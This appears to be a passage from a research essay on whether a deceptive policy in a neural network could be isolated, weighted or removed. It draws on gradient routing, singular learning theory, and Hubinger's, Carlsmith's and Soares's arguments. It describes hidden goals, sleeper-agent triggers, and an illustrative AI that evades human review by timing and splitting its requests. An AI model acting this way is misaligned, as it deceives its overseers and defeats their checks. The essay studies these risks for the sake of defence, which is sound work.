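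This network comes close to the mixture picture by design. Each expert can guide the agent alone, and engineers can remove either one. Because the last layer is linear, the network's logits are a weighted average of the logits each expert would produce alone. But a gate sets the weights based on the input, and nothing requires them to follow Bayes' rule.

The ghost expert could learn its role only because the agent sometimes reached a ghost under oversight. A policy that already hid its goal would go to the diamond whenever it was under oversight. The ghost expert would then get none of the labeled examples that absorption depends on. Worse, the program would label the policy's good behavior as honest and train it into the part that engineers planned to keep.

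Absorption can make up for many missing labels if the labeled and unlabeled examples use the same features. In the Spanish experiment, the unlabeled texts were otherwise like the labeled ones. With deception, however, the unlabeled examples would be the ones that the policy hid best. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

Developers could write their own examples of deception and route those. This might work if a hidden policy relied on the same features as the examples, such as the feature Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in GPT-4o for characters who lie or deceive. But, as with the persona features, deleting the region the examples were routed to could also remove harmless abilities. Ghosal and colleagues assign neurons by source, which doesn't require labeling deception. However, their method removes only what is unique to a source, so a policy that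 many sources reinforced would remain in the shared neurons.

More fundamentally, absorption can redirect only what the network learns from its training examples, so it cannot redirect misbehavior that never occurs in training. Routing could still collect computations that support deception, such as predicting what an overseer will notice, but only if they were useful in training and resembled the labeled examples.

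## What inside a network could serve as a posterior weight

In a Bayesian mixture, a deceptive policy with a posterior weight of one millionth could add at most one millionth to the probability of any action. Measuring such a weight in a trained network would be useful, especially if gradient routing cannot isolate a hidden policy because the policy never misbehaves in training.

A number inside a network would need four properties to serve as a posterior weight. The values for all the rival parts should sum to one, and each value should multiply a complete prediction. Each value should also change during training with its part's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the part assigned to the data. Finally, a small value should guarantee that the part has a small effect. The table compares seven candidates.

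| Candidate | Sums to one? | Multiplies a complete prediction? | Follows log-likelihood in training? | Small value, small effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient fitted to behavior | Yes, by definition | Yes, in the formula | Roughly, at a reduced rate | Only where the formula fits |
| Router's score | In some designs, per token and layer | No, a vector | No | No |
| Subnetwork's weight norm | No | No | No | No |
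| Share of the logits | Yes, but shares can be negative | No | No | Only for direct effects |
| Activation along a direction | No | No, a vector | No | No |
| Share of inputs with the behavior | Yes, if behaviors don't overlap | No | No | No |
| Volume of parameter space | Yes, over all possible networks | Yes, a whole network's | Yes, in Bayesian learning | No, once training has produced that network |

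### Numbers from a single network

The coefficient that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to small transformers has the first two properties by definition. Its log-odds also follow the difference in log-likelihood, but at a reduced rate. The main drawback is that the coefficient is part of the researchers' formula, and nobody has shown that the transformers contain a matching quantity.

A router's scores are inside the network, but they multiply expert outputs of different lengths. An expert with a score of 0.01 and an output of length 500 adds a vector of length 5, while an expert with a score of 0.99 and an output of length 2 adds a vector of length 1.98.

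The norm of a subnetwork's weights is even less informative about its influence. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the neuron's effect on the output unchanged, but raises the norm of its weights from about 1.4 to about 10.

Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of a network adds directly to the output logits. If three parts add 5, −4 and 1 to the log-odds of an action, the total is 2 and their shares are 250%, −200% and 50%. These shares sum to 100%, but they can't be probabilities because one is negative and another exceeds 100%. A small share limits a part's direct effect on the output for that input, but the part can also change what later layers add, as the rank-one adapters did when they caused misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B.

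An activation along a direction has a similar problem, because its effect depends on what later layers do with it. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature could become noticeably more active without causing any misaligned answers. A weak activation could also have a large effect if later weights amplified it.

### A rare behavior can have full control

The share of inputs on which a behavior appears is the easiest candidate to mistake for a posterior weight. Suppose two networks each take a bad action on one input in a million, on average. One is a mixture in which a deceptive policy with a weight of 0.000001 always favors the bad action. The other has a gate that gives the same policy full control whenever a certain phrase appears, which happens in one input in a million.

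In 10,000 random tests, each network has a 99% chance of taking no bad action. If someone who knows the phrase enters it 1,000 times, the gated network takes the bad action every time, while the expected number for the mixture is 0.001, provided the phrase does not change the policy's weight.

The share also depends on which inputs the network receives. If the trigger is a date, the share could go from zero to one when that date arrives, without any change to the network.

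The share also does not follow log-likelihood, because a behavior may predict perfectly whenever it applies and still be rare if the situation it applies to is rare.

### Weighing regions of parameter space

The volume candidate comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same function. The theory treats every possible setting w as a hypothesis. It starts with a prior density φ(w), such as the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. After n examples, the posterior density is proportional to

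φ(w) e^(−nL(w))

where L(w) is the average loss, so e^(−nL(w)) is the probability that the network with weights w gave to the data. Adding up the density over a region of similar networks gives the region's posterior weight. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls such regions "internal models" and describes Bayesian learning as selection between them.

A region can have a large weight because its networks predict well or because it contains many of them. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the required accuracy rises. Near the best network in a region, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting twice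 as close to the optimum.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Equal and opposite changes to u and v cancel out, so the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², these settings would form a disk whose area is proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. In general, λ is d/2 if the data fix all d weights in this way, and lower if some changes to the weights don't affect the loss.

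A short argument connects λ to the posterior. With n examples, the data can barely distinguish between networks whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of nearly optimal networks in a region is therefore proportional to about n^−λ, and each gives the data a probability of about e^(−nL), where L is now the region's lowest loss. Multiplying these gives the region's total weight before rescaling. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total:

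F ≈ nL + λ log n

A lower free energy means a higher posterior weight. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when n is small.

Suppose solution A is simple, with a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 20, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. The log-odds on A are then 30 log n − 0.01n:

| Examples, n | A's advantage from simplicity | B's advantage from accuracy | Log-odds on A |
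|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 207 | 10 | 197 |
| 10,000 | 276 | 100 | 176 |
| 30,000 | 309 | 300 | 9 |
| 32,000 | 311 | 320 | −9 |
| 100,000 | 345 | 1,000 | −655 |

B's posterior weight rises from about 0.01% to more than 99.9% between 30,000 and 32,000 examples. *You Are What You Eat* raises the concern that A could be a simple misaligned solution and B the aligned one the developers wanted. Training might then stop, or get stuck, before B takes over.

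If two solutions have equal losses, the one with the lower λ gains posterior weight as data accumulate. If their λs differ by 1 and all else is equal, the odds on the simpler solution would be about a thousand to one after 1,000 examples and a million to one after a million. Cohen and colleagues' twin programs behave differently, because two fixed programs that make identical predictions keep the same ratio of posterior weights. A region contains many slightly different networks, and more data rule out those that are slightly wrong. This removes more of the volume of a region with a high λ. The effect would count against a deceptive solution if it needed more precise parameters than an honest one, and in its favor if it needed less precise ones.

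### Weights over networks and weights within one

These posterior weights apply to whole trained networks. Suppose deceptive networks have a combined weight of one thousandth and training picks a network at random from the posterior. About one training run in 1,000 would produce a fully deceptive network, rather than every run producing a network with a deceptive part weighted at one thousandth. The small weight would limit a deceptive network's influence only if engineers averaged the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior, much as a deep ensemble does.

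An experiment by Wang and Murfet shows this kind of selection between networks. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, but left all incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses out of the training data. A network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. On the omitted strings, 100 networks averaged 31% accuracy. Most counted, while some checked the nesting.

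They then looked for examples that would raise λ for one solution more than for the other. One set contained strings that were nearly nested but ended with two extra closing parentheses. Adding these to the data raised λ substantially for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed it for those that counted. All 100 networks trained on the new data counted, and their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.4%. A second set of examples raised the average to 49.7%. They had designed it to raise λ for networks that counted, but it lowered λ for both kinds, and more for those that checked nesting.

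λ helped to predict how often training produced each kind of network. But gradient descent is not exact Bayesian sampling. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They find it more reasonable that training ends in a given broad region with probability proportional to its volume. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines a more direct weight over networks, the probability that an optimizer starting from a random initialization ends with a given function.

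Scherlis and Belrose also estimated that a network with randomly drawn starting parameters would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. This is a prior weight, before any data, but it illustrates how little a network's volume limits what the network does, because Pythia 31M fully determines its own output however small its prior weight.

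The distinction also affects how to interpret the switch from generalizing to memorizing that Wurgaft and colleagues modeled as a changing average. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explained the same switch with the free-energy formula. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on linear regression. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of training tasks. It exceeded the estimated λ of the generalizing networks from about the number of tasks at which transformers began to generalize first and memorize later, as the formula predicts.

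The formula also implies that the transformers should always end up with the memorizing solution, because its loss is lower. Yet with 362 or more tasks, they kept the generalizing solution until training ended. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the transformers needed more training, lacked capacity, or departed from Bayesian selection in some other way.

In this account, the whole network moves from one region of parameter space to another, and partway between them it could give intermediate predictions without averaging two predictors. Transformers trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up somewhere between the two solutions, but this alone cannot show whether they contained both.

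### Learning coefficients for parts of a network

Researchers can estimate λ for one part of a network by varying only that part's weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) does this for attention heads in a two-layer language model. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence, had low values, while heads that had memorized many common phrases had higher ones. The values therefore seem to measure how much information a head's weights need to contain. They are not probabilities, and they do not multiply the heads' outputs.

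The researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the estimated values. Nobody knows the exact values for transformers, and even for much simpler three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound.

More recent work measures how each part responds to particular data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) calculates a "susceptibility" for each of the 16 heads in a model with 3 million weights. This measures how, under small random changes to the weights, the loss on one token varies together with the part of the overall loss that depends on the head. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same definition. Susceptibilities can be negative and differ from token to token, so they cannot be posterior weights either.

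Susceptibilities can still help control which parts of a network develop. Wang and Murfet used them to find the tokens most closely connected to the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. When training ignored these tokens, the circuit almost never formed. When training counted them four times, the circuit formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. Changing how much these tokens counted affected how strongly the circuit developed, but the experiment did not measure a weight that followed Bayes' rule.

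Ji and colleagues tested the approach on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. They estimated λ for all 144 of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks on a task that required closing brackets, then removed each part's output and measured how much the predictions changed. The rankings by λ and by this change had a correlation of 0.64, so removing a part with a higher λ tended to change the predictions more. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

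Parts with small individual effects could also have a large effect together. Removing all eight heads in the first layer did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. During training, changes in the sum of the heads' individual sensitivities correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect.

Rare behaviors pose another problem. For a loss that curves like a parabola, a direction in weight space contributes

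½ × cμ / (1 + cμ)

to the estimate of λ. Here μ is the average curvature in that direction, and c depends on how strictly the estimate penalizes extra loss and how far it lets the weights move. With c at 1,000, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes almost 0.5. If a direction has the same curvature on one input in a million and none elsewhere, its average curvature is 0.000001 and it contributes only about 0.0005. The estimate would almost ignore weights that fully control the network's behavior on that input.

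### The closest candidate

The closest thing to a posterior weight in a network is a coefficient fitted to the behavior of small transformers that learn simple tasks with a few known strategies. To show that this coefficient corresponds to something inside the transformers, researchers would have to find an internal quantity they can adjust. Setting that quantity halfway between two strategies should produce the average of their predictions on every input, including inputs where they strongly disagree.

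For large language models, nobody has a list of complete strategies that such a coefficient could weight. Parameter-space volume does not require such a list, and it is a true posterior weight in Bayesian learning. But it would at best estimate how likely training is to produce a deceptive network, and could not limit what that network does.

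## Whether a deceptive policy could be separate from the rest of the network

If training did produce a deceptive network, engineers would want to remove the deception and keep everything else. A deceptive policy needs three things, and a network might store each of them differently:

- abilities, such as language, planning and a model of the world
- a goal other than the one the developers intended
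- a test for when to stop behaving well

Honest behavior needs the same abilities as deceptive behavior, so the network could use one set for both. The deceptive policy's goal might occupy a few weights of its own. The test for when to deceive might depend on a fixed trigger, like the year in the sleeper-agent prompts, or it might be computed anew from each situation.

### How small a goal and a trigger could be

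Evan Hubinger, who later led the sleeper-agent work, is the best-known advocate of the view that honest and deceptive networks differ only slightly. His *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) starts from the fact that training data often don't determine which of several solutions a network will learn. In one of his examples, a classifier could separate two classes equally well by color or by shape during training. Swapping the colors showed that the networks had always learned the color rule. Similarly, if an honest and a deceptive network behave identically in training, the question is which one training will produce.

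The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023) that both networks in Hubinger's analysis have the same model of the world and the same planning procedure, so they differ only in their goals. Carlsmith estimated how many weights that difference would take up. If a model has a trillion weights, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes up at most about a million weights.

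A deceptive policy would need most of these concepts too, since it has to know what its developers want in order to imitate it. It would also need something that turns one of its concepts into a goal. Hubinger sometimes describes this as a pointer, which amounts to the instruction "pursue that". If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), 50 bits would be enough to point to any one of them. At one weight per bit, the pointer would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model.

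A trigger could require just as small a change if the network already represents the date or whether a prompt looks like a test. It would then need only a connection from that feature to the second goal. The rank-one adapters that caused broad misbehavior show that a tiny change can have a large effect when the network already has the necessary abilities.

But a goal that is short to describe doesn't have to be stored in its own part of the network. Carlsmith suspects that when gradient descent turns a concept into a goal, it would largely reuse the weights that already represent the concept. There might then be no separate pointer to delete, and deleting the concept itself would also remove the network's knowledge of it.

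### What ten extra bits imply

Cohen and colleagues' twin programs are the extreme version of this idea. Under their simplicity prior, a deceptive program that is 10 bits longer than the honest one gets 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the honest program's weight.

If the deceptive program is ten bits longer than the honest one, its relative weight is 1/1,024 whether or not the two share any code. Suppose the honest program is a billion bits long. The deceptive program could be the honest one plus a ten-bit switch, or someone could have written it from scratch with no code in common. A learner that stores both programs in full needs about two billion bits, while a single program with a switch needs a billion and ten.

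Ten bits is also only enough to choose one of 1,024 existing features as a trigger, leaving none to specify a second goal. A 50-bit pointer to that goal would divide the weight by about another quadrillion.

The deceptive program might instead be the shorter one. An honest program has to pursue the goal its developers intended, but many long-term goals would give a program a reason to behave well in training, and a bias toward simplicity could select the one with the shortest description. If this made the deceptive program 50 bits shorter than the honest one, the same prior would favor it by about a quadrillion to one.

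Carlsmith considers 50 bits negligible. He is most convinced by the argument that training favors simpler algorithms because they free weights for other uses, and freeing 50 weights in a trillion achieves almost nothing. How much these bits matter therefore depends on whether training really halves a solution's chances with each extra bit. Carlsmith cites some evidence that randomly initialized networks favor simple functions, but says he has not looked into it in depth. A general preference for simple functions would also fall far short of sensitivity to 50 bits in a trillion-weight model.

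Carlsmith also points out that on the strict version, training should tend to produce networks that pursue hydrogen if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, even if every training task involved collecting gold coins. He is skeptical of such predictions.

### What a second copy would cost

A program can call the same subroutine from many places with little added length, but a network can reuse weights only if both computations pass through them. A fully separate deceptive policy would therefore need its own copy of the abilities it uses. If those abilities take up a tenth of a trillion-weight model, the copy would need 100 billion weights. If the honest and deceptive policies instead shared those abilities, a switch between them would need about a million weights, even if the network had to learn a complex new concept for it.

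Training would not favor the copy. As long as the deceptive policy behaves well, the second set of abilities only repeats what the first set does, and those 100 billion weights could lower the loss elsewhere. Gradient descent also cannot directly duplicate a working circuit. It would have to learn the second one from examples that the first already handles well, and these leave little error to correct.

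Networks contain some redundancy, such as the many similar middle layers in Pythia-410m, but training keeps those layers because they all improve ordinary predictions. A copy that stayed idle until the moment of defection would not improve those predictions, so training would not keep it for that reason. A cruder behavior, such as a memorized response to a trigger, could be separate using much less of the network's capacity because it needs little understanding. Such a response could do harm, but it could not involve planning or judging whether anyone was watching.

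A deceptive policy might share more with the rest of the network than a switch between goals would allow. Such a switch requires a general planner that can work toward any goal it is given. In the discussion of *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), a commenter objected that nobody knows how to get gradient descent to produce such a planner. The author replied that this would make deception less likely. If a goal is a large set of habits and rules of thumb, a second goal needs a second set, and a network that suddenly switched goals would at first lack the habits for the new one.

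Carlsmith illustrates the point with two people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith expects the first to be better at it, partly because he would have many tastes and habits that suit the work. He calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. If networks are like this, though, their goals and abilities may be too entangled to change one without the other.

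### Whether the fastest circuit can be deceptive

Testing for the right moment to defect also takes computation. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a system that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal. He suspected that it could not. If a daemon uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and in training it always decides to, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. That circuit would also never decide to stop.

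Christiano thought this would be hard to prove because the parts of a computation can be tangled together. In the extreme case, cryptography could hide the computation's structure, so that no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit. Engineers might therefore have no practical way to remove the daemon and get a smaller honest network, even if one exists.

The same idea applies to time. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarizes the claim that strong pressure for speed could "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception requires, along with Hubinger's reply. The reply goes roughly as follows:

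1. A circuit has to solve a great many tasks, each of which consists of some labeled examples and a new case to classify.
2. Storing a ready-made solution for every task takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a general learning procedure stays the same size.
3. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit therefore contains a learning procedure that finds a policy for the task at hand and runs it.
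4. This inner procedure need not look for the smallest or fastest policy, so the policy it finds could be deceptive.

The argument assumes that the inner procedure would find a deceptive policy on at least one task, and much of the dispute is about whether it would. The 2022 post did not fully accept the proof, and *Musings on the Speed Prior* still allows that some form of speed pressure might prevent deception. If Hubinger is right, though, the deceptive policy would be harder to remove because, unlike in the other cases, the network would construct it while running. The policy would not be in the weights at all, so engineers would have to change the learning procedure instead.

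The 2022 post compares three simple designs that use the same planner:

| Design | Stores, besides the planner | Does before planning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close stand-in for the intended goal | Nothing extra |
| Deceptive, with a switch | The same, plus a second goal and a test | Runs the test |
| Deceptive, by reasoning | Only the second goal | Works out that it should behave well, and what its developers want |

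The switch makes the second design slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so neither pressure for short designs nor pressure for fast ones favors it. The third design can be shorter than the honest one but is slower, because it has to work out the intended goal every time. Whether training favors the third design or the honest one depends on how it weighs length against speed. The post therefore suggests giving a network very little computation per action at first, and adding more only until it performs well.

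Engineers would also have less to remove from the design that uses reasoning than from the switch. A switch has a test that they could look for. In the reasoning design, the ordinary planner works out the result of that test, and only the goal is specific to deception. If pressure for short descriptions did produce a deceptive network, it would tend to produce the reasoning design.

Carlsmith estimated how much extra computation deception would need and how many weights it would save. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence, and deciding to behave well takes at least ten of them. That uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Storing a more complex goal instead would take at most a million weights in a trillion, or 0.0001%. He concludes that deception's disadvantage in speed is probably larger than its advantage in simplicity, but that both could easily be too small to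 matter given the randomness of training. The network might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, which would barely slow it down.

A network could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. As Carlsmith notes, gradient descent might then fix that conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it. But the network could not store the answer to whether it should defect now, because that answer can change.

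### Deception without a deceptive part

Alignment researcher Nate Soares makes the strongest case that there may be nothing specific to remove. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any line of thought that resembles deceiving them. It notices that long, unfamiliar instructions lead to long delays. The cause is that people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI's training blocks it from thinking about that. It treats the delays like any other obstacle:

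1. It looks for patterns and finds that the delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions, and on the kinds of question the operators ask that day.
2. When this line of thought keeps stalling, a monitoring process tries a method that has worked on other problems and translates the whole situation into an abstract graph.
3. A general search procedure finds a solution in the graph, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send about a dozen small requests first.

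The AI has found a way around human review without any single step looking deceptive. The block did not respond because it had never operated on graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares thinks that training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts would do little harm to its abilities, but training it not to recombine useful methods would be "crippling".

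In this story, the AI contains no rule for when to deceive. It deceives because it is good at finding effective ways to do things, and deception is an effective way to get the experiments done. The skills could develop gradually on harmless problems and first combine into deception in a situation unlike any in training.

Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely. Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, asked why the AI would find something as exotic as a graph search before a more ordinary way around the block, and Soares agreed the question was fair. The post also offers only an argument, without measurements.

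It also concerns a broader kind of deception. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* distinguishes AI systems that sometimes deceive people from the narrower case of deceptive alignment, and Soares warns that he may not be using "deception" in the narrower sense. The AI he describes has no plan to behave well now so that it can pursue another goal later. But a network with such a goal could use the same general skills to work out that it should behave well for now. This is the third design in the table, whose only special part is the goal.

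### What each possibility predicts

Demski's ensemble learning hypothesis is the closest thing to a defense of fully separate policies, Hubinger's analysis is the best case for shared abilities with a small switch, and Soares makes the case for deception spread through general reasoning. Experiments could in principle tell these apart:

| | Separate policy | Shared abilities with a switch | Spread through general reasoning |
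|---|---|---|---|
| Removing what is specific to deception | Leaves honest behavior intact | Leaves honest behavior nearly intact | Impossible without losing general skills |
| Removing the parts that honest behavior uses | Leaves a competent deceptive policy | Disables both | Disables both |
| Rare inputs | Slight influence on every input, or full control behind a gate | No effect until the trigger appears, then full control | Deception wherever the network can tell that it pays |
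| Votes among hypotheses | Possible if engineers can run each part | One network has only one vote | Capable networks may agree to deceive |

The ablation in the second row is better for distinguishing a separate policy from a switch. If removing a small part stopped the deception, either could be the explanation. If engineers disabled the parts that honest behavior depends on and a competent deceptive policy remained, only a separate policy could explain it. That result is unlikely in a language model, given the shared core in BERT and the persona features in GPT-4o.

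Deciding between a switch and Soares's account is harder. The sleeper agents don't settle the question, because researchers trained them to have a switch. Removing a direction associated with deception wouldn't settle it either, since Soares would expect this to stop familiar kinds of deception with little damage to the network's other abilities. His account predicts that deception would then return by another route in a new situation, so researchers would have to test the edited network on problems where deception is useful and the old route is unavailable.

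Rare inputs are a problem for all three, but engineers can at least look for a switch. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that even a deceptive network with an excellent test for whether it is in training will sometimes mistake training for a real opportunity. It should therefore be more likely than an honest network to take a catastrophic action, though the probability may be far too low to find an example by sampling.

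The proposed remedy is to estimate that probability from the network's structure. For example, if an action counts as catastrophic only when 20 independent features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. So far, the center's methods have not outperformed a standard technique that samples more heavily from the inputs most likely to cause trouble. The center's methods would also be harder to apply to Soares's AI, whose deception might depend on a different combination of features every time.

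Voting schemes, such as the imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, need at least one honest hypothesis that produces a separate answer. A network with a switch doesn't provide one, because it computes only one answer to each input. Engineers could compare the network with a copy whose switch they had disabled, but they would first have to find the switch, and the vote would then be mostly unnecessary.

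Developers could instead train many networks and have them vote. This would help if the networks settled on different solutions, as Wang and Murfet's did with nested parentheses. In Hubinger's color example, however, every network learned the same rule, so a vote would have revealed nothing. On Soares's account, networks trained for the same task are also likely to agree because deceiving the operators would serve all of their objectives. A weaker network might fail to compute this and disagree, but weaker networks also disagree with stronger ones when the stronger ones are right.
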